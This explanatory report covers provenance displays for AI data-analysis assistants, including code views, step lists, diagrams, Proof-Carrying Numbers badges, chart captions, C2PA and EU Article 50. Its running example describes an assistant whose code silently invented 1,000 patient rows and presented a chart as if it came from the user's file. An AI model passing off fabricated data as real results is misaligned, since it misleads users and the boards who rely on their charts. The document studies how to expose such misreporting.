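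A chat assistant should therefore use the sandbox's record to count real and generated rows, and use a model to examine what the record can't show, such as whether a typed rate has a reasonable source. If the model's output conflicts with the record about whether the program used the spreadsheet, the assistant should rely on the record.

### When the uploaded data is false

A perfect record can trace the clinic's chart back to the spreadsheet, but it can't show that the spreadsheet is accurate. If the receptionist marked every patient as having attended unless someone complained, the record would still show that the chart used all 1,240 uploaded rows. It would show the same if another assistant had made up the data.

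Penkov and Shen found similar problems in their laboratory's older records. Somebody had entered a coating's thickness as 319.4 metres. In another study, two screenshots replaced the original measurement file. A fingerprint could show that nobody had changed the screenshots since they were uploaded, but not what the instrument had measured. Similarly, finding out whether the clinic's patients really missed their appointments would mean checking the spreadsheet against the booking system or asking the people who filled in the spreadsheet.

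## Choosing how much of the analysis to show

The sandbox's record helps the clinic manager only if some of it appears on the screen, but a product can't show all of it. Even for a two-bar chart, the code, printed output, every intermediate table and the origin of each value could fill several pages.

Products and research prototypes have displayed analyses in at least six ways. In *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed postgraduates checking analyses with code and with a diagram. The table uses the average times from that study, and its other reading times are rough estimates.

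| Display | What it reveals about data origin | Reading cost | Would it have exposed the clinic's simulated patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code collapsed | Nothing without a click | None | No |
| Code open | Everything, to someone who reads Python | About 2¼ minutes per analysis | Only if the manager noticed and understood the comment |
| Plain-language steps | Where the data entered, if the steps describe what ran | A few seconds per step | Yes if software logs the steps, probably not if the model narrates them |
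| Editable steps with stated assumptions | What the model expects the data to contain | High, and mostly before any result appears | Perhaps, if the manager opened the loaded table |
| Diagram of data operations | Which tables feed which results | About 2¼ minutes per analysis | Only if it includes tables that the code made up |
| Storyline of a long analysis | Which columns each finding uses | Spread over the whole run | Probably not |

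### For and against collapsing the code

Most people who ask a chat assistant about a spreadsheet can't use the code, so an open code block puts a screenful of symbols between their question and the answer. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and a notebook plugin. Responses averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. The participants used Python regularly but still often lost track of the conversation.

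Showing code may also put beginners off. An experienced ChatGPT user told Xie and colleagues, "I feel exhausted when reading the code, so I'd rather leave it alone." Someone who has never programmed might decide the tool isn't meant for them.

Code can mislead readers who don't understand it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which seeing signs of computation made people think more highly of a result, regardless of its quality. A block of Python above the clinic's chart could make the invented figures look more trustworthy.

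People who can program don't necessarily read the code either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classifies researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code. They mention running the code in 52.8 per cent of the accounts and reading it in only 19.4 per cent. The clinic's program would pass the more common check because it runs without an error.

The main argument against collapsing code is that people tend not to open it. Xie and colleagues interviewed eight people who had each used ChatGPT's data analysis at least five times. Seven hardly ever opened the code while ChatGPT was working, but six inspected it afterwards, especially when the result was important. One of them found a hard-coded value this way: "the logic was awfully smooth, yet the parameter was a synthesized constant." That user would have had little chance of finding it without access to the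 code.

A product should therefore keep the code available, but it has good reasons to keep it closed by default. None of those reasons applies to the data source, which fits on one line:

`Source: 0 of your 1,240 rows. The code made up 1,000 rows.`

The manager can read this in a few seconds, and it doesn't push the answer off the screen.

### Steps in plain language

Some readers will want to know more than where the data came from without having to read code. A list of separate steps can help them, as long as it is built from the operations that ran and not from the model's account of them.

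Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that does this for clickstreams, records of the pages that visitors open on a website. They begin with Gemini's claim that 31.30 per cent of an online shop's South African mobile users leave between putting an item in the cart and starting to pay.

A product manager might reasonably ask which visitors the 31.30 per cent refers to, and would have to combine two pieces of code to find out. One calculates that 67.3 per cent of South African mobile visitors put something in their cart, and the other that 36 per cent reached the checkout. Gemini subtracted the second figure from the first, so 31.30 per cent is a share of all South African mobile visitors. Among those who had put something in their cart, the share who left would be about 47 per cent.

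In Law and colleagues' prototype, the manager can point at the number to see how the system calculated it. A panel lists the filters for mobile devices and South Africa, the percentage of visitors who reached each stage, and the subtraction. The model chooses from nine kinds of operation, but ordinary software carries them out and stores the steps and results. The model then links each number in its answer to a stored result. It could link a number to the wrong result, but the panel would still list only steps that had run.

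None of the nine operations creates new rows, so a model limited to them couldn't have invented the clinic's patients, but it also couldn't have run the clinic's significance test. A general assistant has to run code that nobody anticipated, so it would need the sandbox's recorder to produce a similar list.

Law and colleagues tested the panel in two online experiments with 90 people each. Each participant saw code, the panel, or no explanation, and rated the accuracy of statements about the shop. In the first experiment, every statement was correct, and people with the panel rated them as more accurate than people with no explanation did. In the second, some statements were incorrect, and people with the panel rated those as less accurate than either of the other groups did.

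This is encouraging, because an explanation that made people trust every statement more would have done harm at the clinic. However, the second experiment tested a fact-checking version of the tool, which marks incorrect claims in red, and the colour may account for some of the difference.

### Steps that the reader can edit

An assistant can also ask the reader to approve or change its assumptions before it continues. Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two interfaces for this with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now long out of date.

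Their Phasewise interface divides the whole task into three phases, showing first the relevant columns with the model's assumptions about each, then a plan, then the code. The Stepwise interface handles one small goal at a time, showing a few assumptions followed by a short piece of code. Users can edit everything in both. For comparison, the researchers built a chat interface modelled on ChatGPT's tool. It also listed its assumptions, but users couldn't edit them and had to type follow-up requests instead.

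Eighteen people who were proficient in Python and regularly analysed data tried all three interfaces, with two tasks on each. The researchers chose and altered the datasets so that the model always made mistakes if nobody intervened, and they told participants to find the mistakes.

Even so, in 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while at least one error remained. The researchers gave 13 hints about these errors with the chat interface, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.61). Completion times didn't differ significantly either, and only seven attempts failed altogether, too few to compare.

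Participants' opinions of the interfaces differed much more than their results with them. They felt more in control with both new interfaces than with the chat and found the analysis easier to check, although Phasewise overwhelmed them more. A company that only asked users for their opinions might conclude that the new interfaces prevented errors better, which the study didn't establish.

Editing may have encouraged participants to think critically. One said that when they couldn't edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But participants often wanted to see a result before doing any of this work. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that an assistant first attempt the whole task, then give users plenty of places to check and change what it did.

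Stated assumptions might not have helped at the clinic. The model could correctly state that `missed` contains true and false values and that each row is one appointment. But it would write these assumptions before the program failed to find the file, and the simulated table would fit the first one just as well. The important assumption was that 18 per cent of patients without reminders miss their visits. The manager could have objected if the interface had listed it, but there would be no reason to list a rate that the program was meant to read from the spreadsheet.

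The manager would have had a better chance with Stepwise, which loads the data in a separate step. The manager could have opened the table at that point and seen that it had no dates. All 18 participants inspected tables like this at some stage, and they could do so in the chat interface too. They also made 82 requests in a side panel that let them query the data without interrupting the main analysis. About three quarters of those requests were attempts to understand the data. A request such as "Show me the earliest appointment" would have exposed the clinic's problem.

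### Diagrams of the code

As the model writes code, WaitGPT turns it into a diagram. Lines connect blocks that represent tables, operations such as "filter" or "group", and results. Small pictures of tables move along the lines and shrink when an operation removes rows. The user can click a block to see the data or change a setting.

Xie and colleagues tested WaitGPT with 12 postgraduate students who were generally good at data analysis. The students judged whether the code for ten tasks was correct, using WaitGPT's diagram for some tasks and commented code for the others. Six of the ten programs contained a mistake. Six students judged each of these six programs with the diagram, and the other six judged it without.

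| Mistake in the code | Correct verdicts with diagram, out of 6 | Correct verdicts with code only, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted numbers as if they were text | 5 | 2 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 | 3 |
| Left out a filter | 4 | 5 |
| Kept duplicates, first dataset | 3 | 3 |
| Kept duplicates, second dataset | 4 | 3 |
| Combined values wrongly | 5 | 5 |

The students judged the faulty programs correctly 24 times out of 36 with the diagram and 21 times with code only. The whole difference comes from the sorting mistake, which was easier to find with the diagram because it gave quick access to the table. Without that task, the scores were both 19 out of 30.

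Across all ten tasks, the diagram didn't save time. Students took an average of 141 seconds with it and 136 without. But ten of the 12 said it made them more confident that results were correct. With so few students, a useful improvement in accuracy is still possible, but the study gives designers little reason to expect a large one.

One program was supposed to find the ten employees with the highest current salaries, but it didn't exclude people on leave. Many students missed this. A diagram shows only the operations in the code, so readers have to notice a missing one themselves.

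The clinic's program would cause a different problem for WaitGPT. The parser, which turns code into blocks, treats every table as either loaded from an outside source, such as a file, or produced by an earlier operation. The clinic's simulated table is neither. WaitGPT is also designed for code without branches, while the clinic's program has a fallback. The diagram might therefore show a "Load Data" block for `appointments.csv` and nothing for the 1,000 imaginary patients. To expose simulated data, a diagram needs a separate block for tables that the code creates from scratch, and it must show which path the program took.

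In more recent work, the diagram is the program. *Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) presents a system in which an AI agent adds and removes blocks and an engine runs them. A file enters the analysis through a block that reads it, so a chart with no such block behind it would look wrong even to someone who had never programmed. Some blocks contain Python, though, and could still generate rows, so the reader would also need row counts and origin labels.

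In their example, an analyst looks at the average ratings of film genres and discovers that a block in the diagram has removed records with no rating, about 20 per cent of the total. She asks the agent to count the missing ratings as zero instead, and the averages fall by 0.6. Her request is questionable, since nobody gave those films a zero, but the diagram helped her find a decision that would have been easy to miss in a script.

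The diagram may help the model too. On a benchmark of 104 data science tasks, BobFlow's agent scored 76.9 per cent with GPT-5-mini, compared with 63.5 per cent for an agent that wrote ordinary scripts, and each task cost less. Bai and colleagues don't report testing whether the diagram helps people catch more errors.

### Following a long analysis

An agent that works for an hour may pursue several questions at once and produce dozens of findings, and watching it is tedious. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched for mistakes, but most found the running record of the agent's work illegible. One person without a technical background had given up on evaluating it and said, "I basically trust it."

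*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) displays a long analysis as a storyline chart. In a storyline chart of a film, each character has a line, and the lines meet when characters share a scene. In AdaLens, each line represents a column of data, and the lines meet when columns share a finding. Users can pause or stop part of the analysis, ask for more detail about a finding, or tell the agent to ignore a column. Selecting a finding opens a panel with its chart, code and output.

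Twelve students aged 20 to 26, all with some experience of data analysis and language models, tried AdaLens. They gave it an average of 87.08 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. When they were free to explore, 11 of them went back to earlier findings and looked at the columns or evidence behind them. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the students caught false findings.

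A storyline would probably have hidden the clinic's problem. The simulated table has columns called `group` and `missed`, just like the spreadsheet, so the lines for those columns would continue without a break. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shared columns can't fully reveal data provenance, and they suggest tracking individual rows in future. A simpler improvement would be to change a line's appearance where it starts to carry generated values.

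Readers also come back to long analyses. In *I Need to Find That One Chart*, Gu, Palani and Setlur (2026) studied how ten data workers returned to past conversations with an assistant. They describe long transcripts as a poor fit for analyses that double back and branch. A reader who jumps to the thirtieth finding won't see a source note at the top of the analysis, so every finding needs its own.

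### Whether the results apply to the clinic manager

Most of the people in these studies had much more training than the manager. Even *Flowco* (2025), which evaluated a diagram-based tool with users fairly new to data analysis, recruited its 12 participants through mailing lists and other networks related to data science. Law and colleagues' online participants are probably the closest match to the manager. When a statement was wrong, they did better with plain-language steps than with code.

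If people who know Python overlook missing filters and declare faulty analyses finished, as in the other results, a designer shouldn't expect non-programmers to do better with the same displays. But non-programmers may not share their preferences. A postgraduate may enjoy a diagram that the manager finds as confusing as code.

People also look for different kinds of evidence. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) points out that in Gu and Shang's earlier study, analysts who were comfortable with code went to it, while others preferred explanations or returned to the original data. One product can serve all of them if it doesn't put everything on the first screen.

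### A default view for the clinic

If the clinic's program had worked, the manager would see the answer, the chart and one extra line:

`Source: your file, 1,240 of 1,240 rows    [Steps]`

The renderer writes this line from the sandbox's record, and the model can't change it. The line stays visible whether or not the reader opens anything else.

With the simulated patients, a warning opens above the chart without a click:

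The code made up all 1,000 rows behind this chart and used none of the 1,240 rows in your file.

[See the made-up rows]    [Try again with my file]

Missed appointments by reminder status
(chart)

Source: 1,000 made-up rows    [Steps]
```

The wording is a fixed template, so it refers to "rows" instead of "patients". It avoids "synthetic" and "simulated", which the manager might not know. The first button displays the table, where the missing dates would confirm the problem.

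One click on "Steps" opens a list that the recorder has made:

```
1. Open appointments.csv               Failed: file not found
2. Create a table                      1,000 rows made up by the code

Numbers typed in: 0.18, 0.12
3. Group by "group", total "missed"    1,000 rows in, 2 groups out
4. Compare the two groups              p = 0.008
5. Draw a bar chart                    2 bars, both from made-up rows

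[Code]
```

The model can add a sentence explaining why it took a step, as long as the design makes clear which words are the model's. A second click opens the code at the line for the chosen step, along with the printed output and any earlier failed attempts. An analyst helping the manager would go straight to the fallback instead of reading the program from the top.

A warning that opens by itself can become annoying. Pu and colleagues' interviewees disliked the idea of pop-ups while an agent worked, and one expected to react with "don't tell me what to do". Those pop-ups would have suggested ways to pass the time, which matters less than warning that a chart contains no real data, but people learn to ignore frequent warnings. This warning should therefore open only when generated values reach a result, so a bootstrap wouldn't trigger it.

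The warning should also open when only some of the values are generated, because those values could be all the data in one of the two groups. Its first line should then read "This chart uses some made-up data", with separate counts for each bar.

The manager may have asked for simulated data, perhaps to try out a dashboard. Software can't reliably determine from the conversation whether a particular table is what the user wanted, so the warning should open in these cases too. The manager can close it with one click, and the source line remains.

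The renderer also has to wait for the record before it draws the chart, because if a warning arrived half a minute later, a manager might already have copied the chart.

The same view works for the follow-up question about texting everyone. The warning appears above the answer of 74 avoidable visits. The first entry under "Steps" is the table from the earlier chart, and the code behind it is the program with the fallback.

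## Marking numbers and charts with their source

The source line in the clinic's chat describes the chart as a whole. It can't show whether the model copied each result correctly into its sentences, a problem a product can address by marking individual numbers. The line is also lost when the manager saves the chart as an image, so a product can put a label inside the image.

### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

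A model can retrieve the right figure and still write a different one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) gives the example of economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. The World Bank puts it at 5.7 per cent, but a model might write 6. A citation wouldn't help much, because the reader would see a correct link beside a wrong number. Solatorio proposes that software check each number against the retrieved data just before displaying it.

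The check starts from a structured claim. Despite the name, this is a record from the data source and not something the model asserts:

```
claim_id:   clm_7ef6
indicator:  GDP growth
entity:     Philippines
time:       2024
value:      5.7
unit:       %
```

A claim can also hold metadata, such as the version of the dataset. The developer instructs the model to put every number it takes from the data inside a tag with the claim's identifier, which makes the number a "claim-bound token". With the tag format from Solatorio's sample implementation, the model would write:

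`The economy grew by <claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim> per cent.`

A verifier, which is ordinary software, looks up the claim, converts the number to the claim's unit and compares the two. The developer or the data provider chooses how closely the values have to match.

| Policy | What passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Only the claim's own value | "5.7" passes, "6" fails |
| Rounded | Values that agree after rounding to a set number of decimals | "6" passes if the policy rounds to whole numbers |
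| Alias | The same value in another approved scale | "12 thousand" passes for 12,000 |
| Tolerance | A nearby value, if the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 6" may pass, "6" fails |

Under the tolerance policy, the developer sets an absolute margin δ and a relative margin ρ, and the larger one applies. A number v passes if |v − v\*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v\*|), where v\* is the claim's value. For example, if δ is 0.1, ρ is 10 per cent and the claim's value is growth of 5.7 per cent, "about" followed by any number from 5.13 to 6.27 passes.

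A tagged number that passes the comparison is "verified", and the renderer adds a badge with details of the source. A tagged number that fails is "flagged" and gets a warning. A number without a tag is "bare" and appears without any mark, even if it is correct.

Whether a number gets a badge depends on the policy. The "6" that Solatorio uses to illustrate a wrong number would get one under a policy that rounds to whole numbers. A policy can also be too strict. In the paper's demonstration, the exact policy flagged the model's figure of 5.69 per cent growth because the database held 5.69201612823412. Few readers would understand why a properly rounded number had a warning beside it. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth, and would let data providers publish such rules with their data.

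### Why the renderer awards the mark

If the model could award the badge, the badge would be just more generated text. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) tested something similar by having models describe charts and label the basis of each statement. It then compared the numbers in statements labelled "direct" with reference values, and 3,264 of 4,210 (77.5 per cent) matched. Some of the mismatches may not be the models' errors. For example, two models counted 342 penguins in a chart, which matched the points on the screen but not the unfiltered table behind them. Even so, the models' own labels didn't establish where a number had come from.

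In PCN, the renderer works out each number's status from the claims and the policy alone. Solatorio proves that a tick, the word "verified" or HTML in the model's text can't change that status. The proof doesn't cover what the reader sees, though. If the model types "18% ✓", the renderer treats 18 as a bare number, but the tick still appears beside it on the screen. A product should remove such symbols from the model's text, or use a badge that ordinary text can't imitate.

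The rule is also fail-closed, so a number stays unverified if it has no tag, its tag refers to a claim that doesn't exist, or its value doesn't match. If the verifier crashes under PCN's rule, the badges disappear, which is inconvenient but doesn't mislead anyone. If a product instead gave every number a badge unless the verifier found a fault, a crash would leave every number in the answer with a badge.

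### What the badge guarantees

Solatorio's main result is that every verified number has a matching claim. However, a correct number gets its badge only if the model tags it with the right claim. A stricter policy can remove badges but never add them. The check is fast because each number needs only one lookup and one comparison. Data providers can sign their claims cryptographically, which would let the verifier detect altered records.

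The comparison covers only the value, not the sentence around it. If the model wrote that Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7 per cent but used the tag for the Philippines' figure, the values would match and the number would get a badge. A careful reader could find the mistake by opening the badge's details. A later scheme, *VERITYGATE* (2026), also checks that the evidence the model cites exists and that every name it uses is on an approved list. Before any correction, GPT-4o mini cited non-existent evidence about six times per 150 answers and Sonnet 4.6 once. These checks would still accept a sentence that swapped the clinic's two groups, because both names are on the list.

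A more ordinary weakness is that models sometimes ignore the instruction to tag numbers, as Solatorio accepts in the World Bank blog post *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*. An answer could then contain many correct numbers without badges, and readers might decide the whole system is unreliable. The paper reports that early tagging experiments went reasonably well but gives no figures.

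Readers may also trust the badges too much. PCN checks numbers that come straight from a claim, but it doesn't check reasoning, and Solatorio leaves ratios, totals and other calculated values to future work. In the clinic's answer, 12 and 18 per cent could each have a badge, but "one third fewer" and "statistically significant" would have none. A manager who saw two badges in one sentence might reasonably assume that somebody had checked the whole sentence.

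### Where it is in use

The World Bank has built PCN into Data360 Chat, a chatbot for its development statistics. Other organisations can run the same software with their own data, according to the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot*, and PCN is optional there. The Data360 Chat user guide, *Data analysis (Data360)*, describes two typical badges. "Verified" means the number came from a tool result that the user can trace, and "unverified" means no such result supports it. Marking a number "unverified" is better than leaving it unmarked, since readers can easily overlook a missing badge. The guide also warns that PCN "is not legal or audit sign-off".

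Developers can get the code as free TypeScript and Python packages. There is little sign of outside uptake so far, with five stars (bookmarks by other users) and two forks (copies) on the project's World Bank GitHub page. PCN is a working design with one known deployment, and a company that adopted it would have to measure for itself how often its models use the tags.

### A badge for imaginary patients

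Data360 Chat gets its claims from a database of official statistics. A chat assistant that analyses spreadsheets has no such database for most questions, so its claims would have to come from the tables that the model's own code produces. In the clinic example, the sandbox would turn the two results into these claims:

```
m1:  missed appointments, No reminder,    18%
m2:  missed appointments, Text reminder,  12%
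```

The model writes "18 per cent" with the tag for `m1`. The values match exactly, so the renderer adds a badge to the number, even though it comes from simulated patient data. The World Bank's definition of "verified" would allow this too, because the Python run is a tool and the manager could trace the number to its result. PCN has worked as designed, since Solatorio promises only that a number agrees with its source, but the manager would have been better off without the badge.

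Each claim therefore needs the origin labels from the sandbox's recorder as well as a value. The renderer should award the badge only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The number matches its claim under the policy.
2. The claim has at least one origin label, and every label it has is "file" or "fetched".

The second condition lists the allowed origins instead of banning "generated", because a ban would let through a claim whose origin the recorder couldn't identify. The condition must also require at least one label. Otherwise, if a fault in the recorder left a claim with no labels, the claim would pass because it had no forbidden ones. Constants that the recorder lists separately, such as the 100 in a percentage, don't count as labels here.

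When a number fails, the reader should learn why:

```
for each number in the answer:
    if it has no tag, or its claim doesn't exist:
        show "Not checked"
    else if the claim's labels include generated:
        show "Made up by the code"
    else if they include unknown, or there are none:
        show "Source unknown"
    else if they include typed:
        show "Typed in by the assistant"
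    else if the value doesn't match under the policy:
        show "Doesn't match the result"
    else:
        show "✓ Matches your file" or "✓ Matches " + database name
```

If a result combines the file and a database, the last line should name both. The checks on origin come before the check on the value. Otherwise, if the model had written 20 per cent with the tag for `m1`, the manager would see "Doesn't match the result" and might correct the figure to 18, which is just as imaginary.

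| Number in the answer | Origin of its claim | PCN alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, claim is 18% | File | Verified | ✓ Matches your file |
| 18%, claim is 18% | Generated | Verified | Made up by the code |
| 20%, claim is 18% | File | Flagged | Doesn't match the result |
| 10% as a national rate, claim is 10% | Typed | Verified | Typed in by the assistant |
| 18%, claim is 18% | Unknown | Verified | Source unknown |
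| 18%, no tag | None | Bare | Not checked |

The badge reads "Matches your file" instead of "verified" because readers could take "verified" to mean that somebody had confirmed that text reminders work. The model can still attach the right number to the wrong group, so the badge should open to show the claim's group and measure.

A sandbox can also cover some of the calculated values that PCN leaves out. The code for the follow-up question printed the number of avoidable visits, so the sandbox can turn that result into a claim. "About 74" then matches after rounding, but the claim inherits the label "generated" and the number gets no tick. The model worked out "one third fewer" in its prose, however, so no claim exists for it. Developers can instruct the model to calculate every comparison in code and tag the result. The renderer also has to recognise fractions in words, or "one third" will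 appear without even a "Not checked" mark.

### Labels that leave with the chart

PCN puts its badges beside numbers in the text, but a chart shows its numbers as heights and positions. According to the World Bank's *Data360 MCP*, the agent in Data360 Chat requests a chart of a particular indicator, and the server loads the figures and returns the chart's specification, so the model doesn't have to copy the figures. A general assistant can't rely on this arrangement, because the model writes the program that supplies the data and draws the chart.

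The software around the sandbox should therefore add the label after the program has finished, when the recorder has logged whether the file loaded. The possible kinds of label differ in what happens to them once the chart leaves the chat. The entries below are based on how image files and slides work, so a product team should test them with its own exports.

| Label | Screenshot | Slide | Re-upload of the image |
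|---|---|---|---|
| Caption beside the image in the chat | Survives only if it is in the frame | Lost | Lost |
| Caption inside the image | Survives unless someone crops it | Survives unless someone crops it | Survives as text in the picture |
| Visible watermark across the bars | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Hatching on made-up bars | Survives | Survives in a picture, may vanish if the slide software redraws the chart | Survives, but is unclear without a key |
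| Embedded metadata | Lost | Depends on how the user inserts the image | Survives if the file is unchanged, but the new service has to read it |

A caption is the only visible label with enough room to explain the problem. It is also the easiest to crop because it sits at the edge of the picture. A large watermark is much harder to remove, but it would obscure a chart that a manager requested as a mock-up, and it can't show which parts of a chart are real and which are made up.

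Hatching can show at a glance which bars are made up. If only the comparison group had been made up, its bar would be hatched and the other solid. But many charts already use hatching or dashed lines for forecasts, so each hatched bar also needs a "made up" label next to it. Colour alone would be a poor choice because a slide template may change it and a black-and-white printer will remove it.

A sensible default is to put a caption inside every exported image and add hatching wherever values are generated. If every value in the chart is generated, a light watermark can repeat the warning. When the product builds a slide with an editable chart instead of a picture, it has to add the caption and hatching to that chart too.

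Downloaded tables need a different label because a CSV file has no place for hidden metadata that Excel would keep. The export can add an `origin` column with "made up" in every simulated row. If the manager uploads the table again next quarter, the recorder can read the column and restore the label. It should accept an entry in this column only if the entry lowers confidence in the row. Anyone can type "from file" into a spreadsheet, so a row with that entry shouldn't get a badge unless the service can recognise the row in another way.

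### Wording for someone who never saw the chat

The warning on the manager's screen refers to "your file". A board member who sees the chart on a slide has no file and doesn't know that anyone used an assistant, so the caption in the image needs to make sense by itself:

```
MADE-UP DATA. An AI assistant's code invented all 1,000 rows behind this chart.
It used 0 of the 1,240 rows in the uploaded file.
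```

For the chart with an invented comparison group, the caption would name the group:

```
PARTLY MADE-UP DATA. An AI assistant's code invented every row in "No reminder".
The rows in "Text reminder" came from the uploaded file.
```

Software can fill in both templates from the recorder's counts. Shorter, more polite labels are common, but the board could reasonably misunderstand a chart that carries one.

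| Label | How a board member could read it |
|---|---|
| "Illustrative" | The chart illustrates what happened at the clinic |
| "Sample data" | The clinic took a sample of its patients |
| "Simulated" | Somebody used the clinic's records to make a forecast |
| "Synthetic data" | The data are altered copies of real records, to protect patients |
| "AI-generated chart" | An AI tool drew a chart of the clinic's records |

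"Sample data" is a particularly bad label here. The clinic had 1,240 appointments and the chart has 1,000 rows, so readers could mistake the rows for a sample of real appointments. The program's comment also uses the phrase, and a product that copied it into the caption would be accurate to a programmer but misleading to almost everyone else. "Made-up" may sound harsh to a manager who asked for a mock-up, but it is true of that chart as well. Whether readers act on the plainer wording needs to be tested.

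### What image standards can record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a media file. The record can list the software that made the file and any later edits. The signature lets other software check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The signature doesn't show that the contents are true, so a company could validly sign a chart of invented patient data.

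The standard borrows some of its terms from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains a vocabulary for the source of an image. One IPTC term, "data-driven media", covers visual representations of data that people make through programming or creative work. Another covers media from a trained AI model, and a third covers media from an algorithm that didn't learn from sample content. The clinic's chart is hard to classify because an AI model wrote the program and an ordinary plotting library drew the bars, so a company could defend more than one of these terms. Whichever term it chose would be the same whether the chart showed 1,240 real appointments or 1,000 imaginary ones.

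C2PA lets companies add their own fields, so the signed record could include the row counts and origin labels from the sandbox. That would help another company's software recognise the chart, if it understood those fields and the file still had them. The board would still need the caption, since a screenshot of the chart is a new file without the record. An invisible watermark in the chart's pixels may survive the screenshot, but only software can detect it.

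### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. It also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

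It is unclear whether the clinic's chart needs such a mark. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define an image as a static representation of visual information that humans can see, which would include a bar chart. But they exclude content that results from "simple data processing" and isn't specifically AI-generated, such as a rendered frame. A provider could argue that this exclusion applies to the bars Matplotlib draws. The rule more clearly covers the written summary because it is text. It doesn't cover source code, code comments, or short outputs such as data labels.

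The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood expects them to shape enforcement (*EU AI Act Update*). The European Commission approved their content in July but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. Its official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. A voluntary code of practice gives providers one recognised way to comply.

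Organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and some published text. A deepfake has to resemble a person, object, place, entity or event closely enough to seem authentic. The clinic's two-bar chart doesn't resemble any of these, so the deepfake rule is a poor fit. The text rule could apply if the clinic published the assistant's summary to inform the public about health. But the clinic wouldn't need a label if a knowledgeable person had reviewed the substance first, and that reviewer could approve the text without discovering that the patients were made up.

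Even full compliance wouldn't answer the board's question. If Article 50 does cover charts, it leads to this result:

| | Real appointments | Imaginary patients |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant makes the chart | AI mark | AI mark |
| A person makes the chart in Excel | No AI mark | No AI mark |

The label "Made with AI" would appear on both a sound analysis of all 1,240 appointments and the invented one, because it describes only how somebody produced the chart. A board would reject good evidence if it distrusted every chart with this label, and would accept the invented patients if it got used to seeing it. A product can satisfy the law with a mark in the file's metadata and use the caption to state the number of real rows.

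## Testing whether a provenance display works

The clinic's source line and warnings could seem sensible and still have no effect. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a much more detailed provenance display on 26 researchers at NASA. The display made them trust the AI less, but they kept just as much of its text.

Each participant did two writing tasks based on four papers about exploring Mars. In one, they edited a 300-word AI draft that compared the papers. In the other, they edited an AI-written defence of one paper against likely criticism. A chatbot answered questions about the papers while they worked.

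For one task, the chatbot gave ordinary citations, and clicking a highlighted sentence showed the source passage. For the other, PaperTrail split each answer into separate claims and matched them with claims and evidence in the papers. It also listed, in red, relevant claims that the answer had left out. The researchers varied which display came first.

After each task, participants rated their trust in the model. The researchers measured reliance by comparing the finished text with the draft word by word, scoring an unchanged draft as 1.

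| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several reasons why editing didn't change. Learning a complicated display may have distracted people from the writing. Some may have relied on PaperTrail to point out anything serious, and the display may have raised some people's trust while lowering others'. Time was also short, since participants had about 20 minutes per task and the chatbot took around 90 seconds to answer a question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

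The amount of editing is also a weak measure of reliance. Someone who checked every claim and found no errors would leave the draft alone. The researchers didn't plant any errors or grade the finished texts, so nobody knows how much editing the drafts needed. They excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some for rushing through without using the displays. There were good reasons to do this, but people also rush at work, so the results may not apply to ordinary offices.

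The gap between trust and action could easily appear with charts, since a clinic manager with a board meeting in an hour has little time to investigate. But PaperTrail's users had to compare claims with evidence and then rewrite a text. A statement such as "The code made up all 1,000 rows behind this chart" requires no comparison, and the manager can act on it by not using the chart. It should therefore be more likely to change what people do, though only a test can confirm that.

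### Whether sources and warnings change reliance

General warnings have a poor record. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot set up to take their side. Some saw a banner saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. This group trusted it slightly less, but remained just as sure they had been right and were no more willing to make amends. A banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect.

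The clinic's warning may be harder to dismiss because it is about one particular chart. People may also doubt a bar chart more readily than a flattering account of their own behaviour.

Links to sources do somewhat better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from an imaginary AI system that was wrong half the time. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links reduced the share of people who agreed with it from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. Links also increased agreement with correct answers, from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent.

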